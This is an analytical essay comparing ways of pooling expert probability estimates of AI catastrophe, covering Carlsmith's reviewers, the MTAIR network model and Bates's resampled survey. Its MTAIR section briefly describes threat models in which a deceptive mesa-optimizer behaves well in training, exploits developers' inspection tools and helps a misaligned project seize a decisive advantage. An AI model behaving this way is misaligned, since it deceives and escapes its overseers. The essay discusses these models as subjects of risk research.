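A reader of Carlsmith's post suggested that people should perhaps hesitate more over a very low answer in a chain of premises than over a very high one, because answering 100% is no more controversial than leaving the premise out. One could add any number of near-certain premises, such as that the universe has not ended in the meantime, and ten of them at only 99% would cut the total by about a tenth. In a product, an answer of 99.9% changes almost nothing, while an answer of 0.1% divides the total by a thousand. The geometric mean of odds gives these two answers equal and opposite effects, which is reasonable for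 a single question but much harder to justify for one premise in a chain.

### Taking out one reviewer

The table below repeats all six calculations without the lowest reviewer and then without the highest.

| Rule | All nine | Without Thorstad | Without Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of products | 11.2% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| Product of medians | 9.6% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Product of means | 5.6% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
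| Product of premise-level geometric means of odds | 4.6% | 10.1% | 2.7% |
| Median of products | 3.5% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds of products | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.8% |

Much of the difference between the pooling rules comes from one reviewer, Thorstad. With all nine reviewers included, the highest pooled estimate is more than eight times the lowest. Without Thorstad, it is 2.4 times the lowest, and every rule gives an estimate between 5% and 13%. If Kokotajlo is removed instead, the ratio stays above eight.

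Including Thorstad divides the geometric mean of the odds of the reviewers' products by four. It also more than halves the result when the odds are pooled premise by premise, mostly because of his estimates of 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. It changes the arithmetic mean of the products by less than 1.5 percentage points. Kokotajlo affects that mean far more than Thorstad does, since he and Lifland together account for 73% of it.

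Removing any one of Thorstad, Garfinkel, Aschenbrenner or Anonymous 1 nearly doubles the median of the products, by exactly the same amount in each case. The median of the remaining eight is halfway between Tarsney's 3.5% and Nanda's 9.0%, with no answers in between. The jump comes from the small size of the panel and the gap between these two answers, not from how far Thorstad's answer is below the others, which has no effect on the median.

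One reader of the post laughed at Thorstad's total and linked to a calibration exercise, which trains people to match probabilities to how often things happen. Another commenter said that tiny probabilities are not wrong in principle, since anyone who spreads their belief over millions of possibilities must give most of them very little, but agreed that some numbers in the table were "pretty ridiculous". Pooling rules can't show whether Thorstad's number reflects strong arguments or overconfidence, but the geometric mean of odds depends heavily on it. Raising his product from about 1 in 4.5 million to 1 in 10,000 increases that mean from 1.3% to 2.6%, and raising it to 1 in 1,000 increases it to 3.4%. Even the larger change adds only about a hundredth of a percentage point to the mean of the products. Most people would already call a forecaster who answered 1 in 1,000 very sceptical, so the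 geometric mean is sensitive to distinctions that few forecasters have had the chance to practise.

For its nuclear forecast, Samotsvety dropped the lowest and highest answers and took the geometric mean of odds of the rest. Doing the same to the nine products removes Thorstad and Kokotajlo and gives 3.6%, while doing it premise by premise gives 8.3%. Trimming therefore limits Thorstad's influence, but the result still depends on whether the premises are multiplied before or after pooling. Premise-level trimming also removes different people each time. For example, it drops Anonymous 1's answers on timelines and alignment difficulty because they are the highest, and the one on high-impact failures because it is the lowest.

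### The three incomplete rows

The results so far leave out Soares, Wallace and Anonymous 2, because their rows don't contain six numbers. Excluding them removes the highest overall answer and the second lowest.

All twelve reviewers stated an overall probability, so pooling those probabilities can include the three missing reviewers. Two of the probabilities are inequalities, and the simplest treatment is to count Soares's "more than 77%" as 77% and Anonymous 2's "less than 0.001%" as 0.001%.

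| Rule | Stated answers, all twelve | Stated answers, the nine with complete rows | Products, the same nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.2% |
| Median | 2.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The mean falls by a third from left to right, although no reviewer's estimates changed. The drop from 16.8% to 13.6% comes from excluding three reviewers, including Soares, who alone contributed 6.4 of the 16.8 points. The drop from 13.6% to 11.2% comes almost entirely from Kokotajlo, who stated 65% but whose premise estimates multiply to 44%.

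The median and the geometric mean of odds barely change when both Soares and Anonymous 2 are left out. The two are on opposite sides of the median, so the median of the remaining ten is still 2.75%. The geometric mean of odds is stable only because the two omissions happen to cancel. Leaving out Soares alone would lower it to 0.8%, and leaving out Anonymous 2 alone would raise it to 2.4%.

Taking inequalities at their bounds also affects the pooled estimates. If Soares's real answer were 95%, the mean would rise to 18.3%. If Anonymous 2 meant 1 in 10 million, which is equally consistent with "less than 0.001%", the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.3% to 0.9%. Neither change moves the median. The doubts about Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's overall answers matter less. With Garfinkel at 0.4% or 2% and Kokotajlo at 44% or 65%, the mean of the twelve estimates ranges from 15.0% to 16.9%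 and the geometric mean of odds from 1.2% to 1.5%, while the median does not change.

One could instead use the incomplete rows at the premise level. Soares's quick attempt at all six premises multiplies to 69%, and adding it to the nine products raises their mean from 11.2% to 17.0%. Including his answers and Wallace's five in the premise means raises the product of those means from 5.6% to 7.4%. But Soares put two premises at 100%, which has infinite odds, so taking the geometric mean of odds requires first deciding whether he meant 99%, 99.9% or something else.

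Wallace's 2% is near the middle of the stated answers and depends mostly on his 10% for timelines rather than on general optimism. His next four answers multiply to 17%, higher than the matching figure for seven of the nine reviewers with complete answers. Leaving him out therefore removes both the lowest timelines answer and a fairly worried view of what would happen once APS systems arrived.

### Which number for which purpose

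If a funder thinks that one of the nine reviewers is roughly right but has no idea which, the funder's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is the mean of the nine reviewers' products. The mean is the natural figure for decisions whose value rises in proportion to the risk. For example, a programme that would cut the risk by a tenth removes 1.1 percentage points if the risk is 11.2%, and 0.13 points if it is 1.3%.

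The mean's weakness is that it depends on which reviewers were chosen. If the other eight had all answered zero, Kokotajlo's answers alone would still put it at 4.8%, and Open Philanthropy had deliberately approached some people for their strong views. Adding a second reviewer with Kokotajlo's answers would raise the mean from 11.2% to 14.4%, and adding one with Thorstad's answers would lower it to 10.1%. The other pooling rules are no less sensitive to the choice of reviewers. The same additions would move the median to 6.3% or 2.9%, and the geometric mean of odds to 2.0% or 0.45%.

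The median of the products describes the panel well, because half the reviewers are on each side of it. It is a poor guide for a funder, because it would still be 3.5% if the four most worried reviewers had all answered 99%.

The geometric mean of odds makes the most sense for forecasters who can distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 5 million and whose extreme answers rest on evidence the others lack. Open Philanthropy's form asked only for rough probabilities, so taking Thorstad's total that literally is hard to justify.

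Pooled premises show where a panel disagrees and let readers substitute their own numbers, but they are less reliable for working out what follows from a substitution. If it became certain that APS systems would be feasible before 2070, replacing the pooled timelines figure with 100% would raise the product of the means from 5.6% to 9.0%. Giving every reviewer 100% on timelines and averaging their new products gives 16.0%, or 18.1% if the reviewers who had expected APS systems also gain weight for having been right. Multiplying the means gives about half of either figure because it again leaves out the link between reviewers' views on alignment difficulty and on disempowerment.

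### The rules against the people

Kokotajlo's product, the highest, is about two million times Thorstad's, the lowest, while the highest pooled figure is about eight times the lowest. Without Thorstad, the highest product is about 108 times the lowest, and the highest pooled figure is about 2.4 times the lowest. All six pooled figures for the nine reviewers fall between Aschenbrenner's 0.52% and Levinstein's 11.4%, so three reviewers are below all of them and three are above.

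A factor of eight is still large for a headline. It is close to the tenfold range within which Carlsmith's own central estimate moved.

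## The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, 2021–2022

Carlsmith's six premises describe one route to catastrophe. In the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, a team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander tried to map several routes at once, as a network of questions to which experts could later assign probabilities. The team started from a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019 to show the points on which people disagree about AI risk. It published a series of eight posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, beginning in July 2021, and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, in June 2022.

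### What the team built

The team drew the network in Analytica, a program for building decision models. Each node is a disputed claim or an uncertain quantity, such as how fast computing hardware will improve. An arrow from one node to another means that information about one changes the probability of the other, whether or not one causes the other. Nodes can combine through AND, OR and NOT, or through formulas. The team grouped them into modules by subject, such as hardware or safety research.

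Most of the arrows lead towards high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the team's term for machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do. The failure outcomes come after HLMI. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* treats them as points of no return, because the ways a catastrophe could then play out are too varied to model.

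One outcome needs a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that one project or coalition becomes powerful enough to neutralise any opposition. If its interests are badly enough misaligned with humanity's, the team assumes that catastrophe follows. The other outcomes are forms of "loss of control", in which nobody gains such an advantage:

- In a slow-rolling catastrophe, many AI systems pursue imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and civilisation goes irreversibly off course.
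- In a correlated automation failure, many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from people.
- In "extreme Moloch", the systems do what their users want, but competition between the users destroys most of what people value.

Extreme Moloch doesn't require technical misalignment, and the decisive-advantage outcome can also happen because the people in charge have bad aims. Carlsmith left out both kinds of case, so a total from this network would have covered more scenarios than his 5% estimate and would not have been directly comparable to it.

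### One path, with invented numbers

The path below starts with a question about how machine learning works and ends with a misaligned project in control. The team published the questions, but the probabilities here are invented for illustration and are conditional on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arriving.

| Question | Invented answer | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system contain a mesa-optimizer, a learned algorithm that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective? | 60% | 60% |
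| If so, does it act as intended in training while its objective fails to carry over to other settings? | 80% | 48% |
| If so, is the mismatch dangerous? | 50% | 24% |
| If so, do the developers fail to stop deployment? | 50% | 12%, an "inner alignment failure" |
| Are people unable to correct the system as they go? | 80% after an inner alignment failure, 20% otherwise | 27% |
| Have they also failed to align it ahead of time? | 70% | 19%, misaligned HLMI |
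| Is the leading project misaligned? | Yes if its HLMI is, otherwise 10% because of its people | 27% |
| Does that project gain a decisive advantage? | 30% | 8% |

*Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization*, which covers the first four rows, illustrates the problem with an algorithm trained to find its way out of mazes. All the doors in the training mazes are red, including the exit, so the algorithm may learn to search for red doors very efficiently. It would then do well in training but go wrong in a maze where the exit is another colour.

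Part of the evidence for the first row comes from analogies with present-day machine learning, firms in an economy, and humans as products of natural selection. The model starts from a prior probability and updates it according to how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if mesa-optimizers arise than if they don't. For example, a prior of one in three gives odds of 0.5. If the evidence from the three analogies is 2, 1.5 and 1 times as likely if mesa-optimizers arise, the odds become 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

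The team represented safety research as multipliers on some of the later probabilities. They allowed for one multiplier to increase the risk, because a deceptive system might exploit weaknesses in the tools developers use to inspect it.

With real inputs, the software would have estimated probabilities by Monte Carlo simulation. It would have drawn a value for every uncertain input, followed the model's logic through to the outcomes, and repeated this many times. The estimated probability of a given failure would have been the share of runs that ended in it.

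The first four rows of the table form a chain like Carlsmith's, but the other rows do not. If inner alignment failure became impossible, the total would fall only from 8.1% to 6.8%, because people can fail to correct a system for other reasons and the project's own people can be the problem. By contrast, setting the probability of any of Carlsmith's premises to zero makes his product zero.

The network also shows, as the table does not, that deception affects the path at four points. A deceptive mesa-optimizer behaves well only until it can safely stop. Whether the mesa-optimizer is deceptive affects whether the mismatch is dangerous and whether developers notice in time to stop deployment. Deception also makes later misbehaviour harder to catch and makes the system more likely to seek influence, which affects whether the project pursues a decisive advantage. Soares argued that chains hide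 common factors like this one. The network can give such a factor its own node without forcing every route to pass through it.

The team thought the logic of the model's loss-of-control section was more binary than it should be. That section leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control and cases where some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not. The model also has no loops, so it handles feedback badly, for instance between AI progress and the economic growth that funds more of it.

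Replacing a chain with a network doesn't remove the bias that Soares and Carlsmith argued about. To forecast when HLMI arrives, the team modelled several technical approaches and used the date of the earliest to succeed. If the errors in those dates are independent, the earliest date will tend to be too early. But each approach also has to meet several requirements, and the date estimated for the last one will tend to be too late. The team didn't know which bias was larger and corrected for neither.

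### What the team planned to ask experts

The last post in the series, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, sets out the plan for getting experts' views into the model. Where everyone agrees on the structure of a problem, the team would ask experts to confirm the network and attach probability distributions to its nodes, "perhaps averaging their opinions for each node", and then run the simulation. This applies the method of pooling the premises to a network. The team did not think AI risk had an agreed structure, because experts disagree about which claims matter and what the terms mean, as well as about the numbers.

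The team's first exercise was a pile sort, a method from anthropology and sociology. An expert gets a set of cards with terms from AI safety, arranges them in groups that seem useful, adds cards for any missing terms, and explains the choices while an interviewer asks questions. The team could then compare the groupings to see whether the experts understood the subject in the same way. The exercise did not involve probabilities, and when the post appeared the team had tried it only on its own members.

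Experts would answer quantitative questions later, giving a level of confidence or a full distribution with each best guess. Some answers might change the structure of the network. For example, a hardware expert might say that progress depends on whether AI speeds up economic growth before HLMI arrives, and the network would then need a new arrow as well as a number.

The team had not settled how to combine the answers. It mentioned taking a weighted average across experts or using only some of them, and it wanted users to be able to substitute their own estimates. It also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-range forecasting and the chance that the model's structure was wrong, which would reduce confidence in the result. That seems sensible, but a user who discounts the model's result needs another estimate to combine with it. If the model gives 8%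 and a user gives it half the weight, the answer is 4% plus half of the user's estimate without the model. That estimate could easily matter more than the experts' numbers.

### What averaging each node would have done

The main attraction of a network is that it can represent shared causes. Averaging experts' answers node by node can lose them again.

In MTAIR's network, for example, faster AI progress leaves less time to correct a misbehaving system and widens the lead of whoever is ahead. Suppose an expert thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and gives misaligned high-level machine intelligence and a decisive advantage an 80% chance each if progress is fast and 20% each if it is slow. Each then has an overall probability of 50%. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 34%, but multiplying the two overall probabilities gives 25%. The gap would be the same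 if a hundred experts all held exactly this view.

A Carlsmith-style chain avoids the error because the expert estimates the probability of a decisive advantage given misaligned HLMI, which for this expert is 68%. The expert has to work that out unaided, allowing for the fact that misalignment makes fast progress more likely. A network can calculate it, but only if the expert gives separate answers for fast and slow progress, and the number of answers grows quickly as inputs are added. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no inputs needs 32 probabilities. The team gave this as one reason for not using a standard Bayesian network. In Analytica, a formula can replace the table of probabilities, which saves effort, but then the formula's author, not the expert, decides how the causes interact.

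Averaging experts' conditional probabilities can mislead even when the experts have given all of them. Suppose Expert A gives a 90% chance that some project gains a decisive advantage, a 60% chance of catastrophe if one does, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if none does. Expert B, who worries about loss of control instead, answers the same three questions with 10%, 10% and 60%, respectively.

A's overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55%, and B's is also 55%. Averaging their estimates at each node gives a 50% chance of a decisive advantage and a 35% chance of catastrophe with or without one. The pooled network therefore gives 35%, which is 20 points below both experts' figure. Each expert thought the more likely scenario was the more dangerous one, and averaging each node separately loses that connection. In the shuffled panel at the start, averaging each premise caused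 the opposite error, raising a shared 9% to 25%. When there are several routes to the outcome, it is hard to tell in advance which way the error will go.

As in a chain, problems arise when experts' disagreements on different nodes are correlated. One remedy is again to pool the results, here by running the whole network once for each expert. Analytica could have supported this because its nodes can hold separate values for different viewpoints. But every expert would still have to accept the same network. Someone who thinks "mesa-optimizer" is a confused concept could not honestly give a number for the first row of the table above, and leaving such people out would bias the result towards those who already worry about mesa-optimizers. The team gave this as a reason to settle terms before asking for probabilities.

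### Why the numbers never came

Alex Bates, whose 2022 survey produced the 1.6% headline estimate, still expected definitive figures from MTAIR that year. The project does not appear to have published any expert's estimates for the network or a combined headline estimate. The series ends with the plan for eliciting estimates, and the summary report describes an initial implementation that could accept them as probabilities.

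The team attributed the missing estimates partly to a shortage of labour. Replying to a reader who wanted a version with numbers, Englander wrote that "we haven't gotten yet to much of the quantitative part", or to formal elicitation. The software could already accept a user's own figures and update its results, and the team had built a dashboard for this. But several areas needed more work, and everyone was busy on other parts of the model. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory had funded the project for only one year, and members from outside the laboratory began as volunteers.

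The other obstacles would have remained even with more staff:

- The right expert varies from question to question, and may be an AI safety researcher, a cognitive scientist or an evolutionary biologist.
- The people at the front of a field have the least time to spare.
- Experts may be better at proposing models than at forecasting, in which case the probabilities should perhaps come from generalist forecasters.
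- The team had not found a way to summarise the pile sorts except by long qualitative discussion.

The team also allowed that the conceptual map might turn out to be worth more than any estimates from it.

MTAIR's method would have helped with reviewers who read the same premise differently, but because of this caution it produced nothing that anyone could pool. Carlsmith's reviewers filled in a short form, and their answers, though flawed, can be examined.

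### Automating the map

Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn a written argument about AI risk into a Bayesian network. AMTAIR first extracts the claims and how they depend on one another, then adds probabilities. Meyer reports extracting Carlsmith's argument in minutes, compared with weeks by hand, but he describes the extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary.

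Meyer's stated aim in using several experts' numbers is to compare their worldviews. He also proposes connecting the networks to prediction markets so that they update as prices move. In the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, he notes that experts often work from different implicit models, which makes aggregating their judgments problematic. Extracting a separate network from each author's text would keep each author's links intact. But two such networks may share so few nodes that only their final probabilities could be pooled, and only if both networks end in the same event.

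Easier extraction doesn't settle which network is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the field's technical foundations, still lists the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters as contested.

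## Bates's resampled survey of 2022 and the dispute over its 1.6% headline

While the MTAIR team was still building its network, Alex Bates collected numbers with a much simpler form. Bates, a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund wanted arguments that would change its probabilities. It estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe from AI that has escaped human control if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It considered a move below 7% or above 35% a major change and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would alter its direction, and Bates arrived at 1.6%.

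He got there from 42 completed forms. Other ordinary ways of combining the same forms give figures as high as 23.2%.

### The form and the answers

Bates searched the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong for models that set out steps to catastrophe and gave each step a probability. He found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it, so he adapted Carlsmith's chain to the fund's question. He dropped the timelines premise because the fund took the arrival of AGI as given. He added a premise that nobody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task because the fund was asking only about out-of-control AI. He recruited respondents through the two forums and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen of the 42 respondents described themselves as experts, fully or marginally.

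| Premise, assuming AGI exists and all the rows above are true | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
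| AGI meets "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six rows | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the overall question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Every figure except the product is a geometric mean of odds. The experts were more worried than the full group, and Bates traced almost all of the difference to the fifth premise, which he called containment. This slightly overstates its effect. If the experts had given the full group's 57.0% for that premise, their product would have been 22.2%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap. The rest comes mostly from the premise about deliberate misuse.

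Respondents wrote a half as "50%", "50" or "0.5", and Bates used a check question at the end of the form to work out what each person meant. He also changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, because those answers have odds of zero and infinity. He left other answers alone, so an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than one of 100%. The 1% floor raises the 1.6% headline slightly. Each zero on a premise, if counted as 0.1% instead, would lower the headline by about a twentieth of its value.

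Bates himself listed several faults in the form. It did not specify whether respondents should assume that no other disaster happens first, and respondents understood "alignment" in different ways. Some thought the true value was likely to be either high or low, but could enter only one number. The form also omitted the fund's assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Seven respondents did not expect AGI by then, though Bates found no significant difference between their answers and the others'.

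### Five thousand synthetic estimates

Bates borrowed his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, which is that the universe ought to contain many civilisations but nobody has seen one. The number of civilisations is estimated with the Drake equation, which multiplies several uncertain factors. By Bates's account, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord gathered published estimates of each factor, picked one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. Some of the products are tiny, so there can be a good chance that there are no civilisations even when the average number is huge. Bates quotes an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none.

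Bates did the same with his survey. For each premise he drew one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers, and he repeated this 5,000 times. Each product is a synthetic estimate that can combine a pessimist's answer on one premise with an optimist's on the next. About half of the estimates were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%, and the geometric mean of their odds was about 1.6%.

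Bates attributed the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to accounting for uncertainty. Multiplying four draws of 60% and one of 10% gives 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% cannot raise that figure. He argued that high and low draws therefore do not cancel out, and that people who multiply their single best guesses overestimate the risk.

He is right about individual products, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a chain has two premises, and each is equally likely to get an answer of 30% or 90%, so the mean answer is 60%. The four possible products are 9%, 27%, 27% and 81%. Three of them are below 36%, but the 81% brings the mean of all four up to 36%, the same as 60% × 60%. Spreading out the answers to each premise around the same mean, while keeping the premises independent, lowers the typical product but doesn't change the mean product.

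The analogy with aliens fails for a related reason. The Drake equation estimates a number of civilisations, and the chance that there are none depends on the whole distribution of that number, whereas a synthetic estimate is already the probability of the event. One commenter on the essay adapted Alexander's coin to argue that if God's toss decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the risk is 18% and taking the mean is fine.

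### Eight figures from one survey

Several of the figures below were not in the original essay. Bates worked them out in the comments when readers asked.

| What he pooled | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Answers to each premise, then multiplied | Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% |
| Each respondent's own product | Arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Answers to each premise, then multiplied | Arithmetic mean | 9.74% |
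| Synthetic estimates | Arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Synthetic estimates, after removing outliers | Geometric mean of odds | About 7% |
| Each respondent's own product | Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Synthetic estimates | Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

**The two figures near 9.7%** are the same quantity, calculated exactly and by sampling. The product of the mean answers equals the average over all possible combinations of answers, about 5.5 billion here, from which Bates drew 5,000. After a commenter pointed out that this statistic needed no sampling, Bates multiplied the column means and got 9.74%. He attributed the remaining difference to missing answers, but chance variation in 5,000 draws is enough to explain it.

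The mean rises from 9.74% to 17.3% when each forecaster's answers are kept together, because drawing answers at random removes the covariance between them. Keeping answers together also roughly doubled the mean for Carlsmith's nine reviewers.

The increase from 9.74% to 18.7% comes entirely from the change in pooling rule. Many answers were close to 100%, and the geometric mean of odds gives these extra weight. On average, it raises the pooled probability of each premise by about 11% of its value, and six such increases almost double the product.

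The two lowest figures, 1.6% and 2.3%, differ by less because the order of pooling does not affect a plain geometric mean, and odds are close to probabilities except when the probabilities are high. Some real respondents were pessimistic about every premise, so real respondents had more high products than synthetic ones, and those products raise the figure from 1.6% to 2.3%.

To find the geometric mean of the 5,000 estimates, Bates had to take the 5,000th root of their product, which was too small for his computer to handle. He used an approximation that he considered close enough. A reader told him that averaging the logarithms would have avoided the problem.

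A reader asked Bates to try something like Samotsvety's practice of dropping the highest and lowest forecasts. The reader thought outliers were a bigger worry here than in a team of practised forecasters, because some respondents might have spent little time on the form or disliked its structure. When Bates removed extreme answers, the geometric mean of odds rose more than fourfold, to about 7%. His description mentions only the lowest tenth of the answers. If he left the highest tenth in, some of the rise comes from trimming on one side. He accepted that outliers were an important limitation he had overlooked, and noted that after the cut only the answers on containment were still spread over an order of magnitude.

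The 23.2%, which is the geometric mean of odds of respondents' direct answers, is the hardest figure to reconcile with the rest. Bates compared it with 18.7% and concluded that people's overall answers roughly matched their premises. But the 18.7% comes from pooling the answers to each premise before multiplying, which mixes different people's answers. Multiplying each respondent's own answers first and then taking the geometric mean of odds gives 2.3%, a tenth of the figure for direct answers. Some of that gap could come from catastrophes that the six premises leave out, and some from the multiple-stage fallacy. The data cleaning also matters, because a 0% answer to the overall question was counted as 1%, but a product of several low answers could fall to one in a million, and the geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to such products.

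Bates described 1.6% as the community's current best guess, although he told a commenter that almost every participant had put the overall risk higher. When another reader asked how both could be true, he replied that most respondents were wrong because they had given single probabilities and ignored the uncertainty around them. That answer relies on the claim that spread lowers the expected risk, which the example with 30% and 90% contradicts.

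### Coins and bets

Most of the early comments were about the choice of mean. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, but had no part in the contest, proposed an experiment with two coins. The first coin is fair. If it lands heads, the second coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, and if it lands tails, the second has a 1% chance. Overall, the second coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But the geometric mean of the two chances of heads is 9.9%, and the same is true for tails, so the two means don't add up to 100%.

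This objection was to a rule Bates had not used. He had pooled odds, which gives 50% here, but his text said only "geometric mean", and he corrected the wording. The commenter then offered a less symmetrical case, in which pressing a button either wins $80 or loses $20, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so pressing the button gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and a person who believed that figure would expect to lose about $11 and would refuse a good bet.

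The Future Fund's announcement had described its probabilities as betting odds it considered fair, which favours the arithmetic mean. The choice of mean also decided whether the essay challenged the fund, since 9.65% is inside the range from 7% to 35% and 1.6% is far below it. Bates pointed out that the fund had also said applicants need not share its conception of probability.

Another commenter defended Bates's choice in part, because the coins have known chances of landing heads, while the survey collects people's forecasts, and there is a respectable case for pooling forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting and AI researcher, had made that case in a primer on the forum. Dietrich and List offer a related theoretical defence of geometric pooling when everyone has the same information. In another thread, a defender of the rule wrote that it had performed best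 on complex questions under both of the usual scoring methods, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and that nobody had given a clear reason to treat AI differently. The same person also objected that a single alarmed forecaster can keep an arithmetic mean high.

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paper that Bates had borrowed from, was prominent among those who disagreed with Sevilla's primer. The commenter who cited both men concluded from their exchange that the geometric mean of odds is a good default for forecasters with similar knowledge, with a number of exceptions, and thought Bates had "vastly exaggerated" how confident anyone should be in it. That seems fair, because the method's track record comes from questions that people could later check, and its accuracy in pooling single forecasts is a poor test of how well it pools products of six probabilities.

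The commenter who used the coin example settled on a compromise, which was to pool different people's estimates of each premise by the geometric mean of odds, carry the remaining uncertainty through the chain, and take the arithmetic mean of the resulting distribution before betting. This applies Sevilla's rule to disagreement between people and the ordinary laws of probability to one's own uncertainty.

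### Forecasts or possible worlds

Bates's main claim was about the distribution, that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He said he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and didn't want to argue over averages. He compared relying on an average to a shop ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the mean number of legs per person.

But the distribution and the 1.6% headline depend on different interpretations of the same 5,000 synthetic estimates. If the estimates are equally likely possible worlds, the chance of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean. A commenter pointed out that the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of these worlds, which alone add at least about 2.7 percentage points to the mean, already more than 1.6%. If the estimates are forecasts, the geometric mean of odds is defensible, but then the share below 3% describes how much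 the respondents disagree and does not directly measure the chance of living in a safe world.

Bates defended separating low-risk and high-risk worlds with the example of a house. An estate agent tells you that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder tells you that the chance is 50% for houses wired by an electrician named Smith and 1% for all others. Your own house's risk is either 50% or 1%, not 10%, so the first thing to do is find out whether Smith wired it. Bates wanted funders to treat AI the same way, by preparing one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk world, and by spending more on finding out which is real.

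The survey can't show whether AI risk has that form. One commenter imagined a respondent who is sure that survival depends on an actual coin toss in 2040, and another who thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Both would answer 50%. Only the second respondent has a high-risk and a low-risk world in mind, but Bates's method treats their answers identically.

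The commenter with the coins also pointed out that an overall risk of 10% can be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and otherwise 0.1%. In the second case the risk is already almost settled either way, but people may still be able to change it if they can influence what settles it. For example, a panel's answers might be sharply divided because most developers would build dangerous systems and a few careful ones would not, and policy could still change which developers build AGI. The 42 forms don't show whether anyone can influence what settles the risk, so Bates's advice on strategy needs evidence from elsewhere.

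### What random draws erase

Bates called his method "incredibly brittle" to correlated premises, and in the comments he agreed that this was the strongest argument against the essay. A reader illustrated the problem with two forecasters, Aida, who gives 10% to each of six premises, and Bjorn, who gives 99% to each. Multiplying the premises gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn. The arithmetic mean of these results is 47%, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.4%. Bates preferred 0.4%, because the arithmetic mean would barely change if Aida's result were, say, 1% instead of one in a million.

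That reply addresses the choice of mean but not the random draws. Two people and six premises give 64 possible synthetic forecasters, 62 of them mixtures of Aida and Bjorn. Over all 64, the arithmetic mean is 2.6% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.1%. Drawing at random thus lowers the arithmetic mean by a factor of eighteen and the geometric mean of odds by a factor of about four, although neither person's estimates have changed.

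To show that his respondents were less extreme than this, Bates posted a table of the correlations between their answers. He found more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment premise, and more of it was positive than negative. He accepted this as some evidence of a general factor of optimism, but still thought independence was a reasonable assumption. The reader who had raised the problem was partly reassured. Another reader objected that Bates should have correlated the logarithms of the probabilities, not the raw probabilities, because the answers in a chain are multiplied together.

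A third reader suggested a better test, which was to compare the synthetic estimates with the products of each respondent's own answers. The two would have the same distribution if respondents' answers were independent across premises. Bates made this comparison, which produced the 17.3% and 2.3% figures. He concluded that the random draws might be lowering the result by about half, and that such an error was tolerable when the uncertainty spans an order of magnitude. The random draws lower the arithmetic mean by 44% and the geometric mean of odds by about 30%. Both losses are smaller than the gap between the two means, but the 44% is a bias in a known direction that Bates could have avoided by multiplying each respondent's own answers together.

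Resampling spreads very low answers across more forecasters. Bates counted 19 answers below 10%, which came from only ten of the 42 respondents because some gave two, three or four. About a quarter of the real respondents therefore have a very low answer somewhere in their chain, but with random draws at least 37% of synthetic forecasters would have one or more. The reader who asked about outliers had made the same point, noting that a person with extreme answers to three premises appears in roughly 3 in 42 synthetic estimates instead of 1 in 42.

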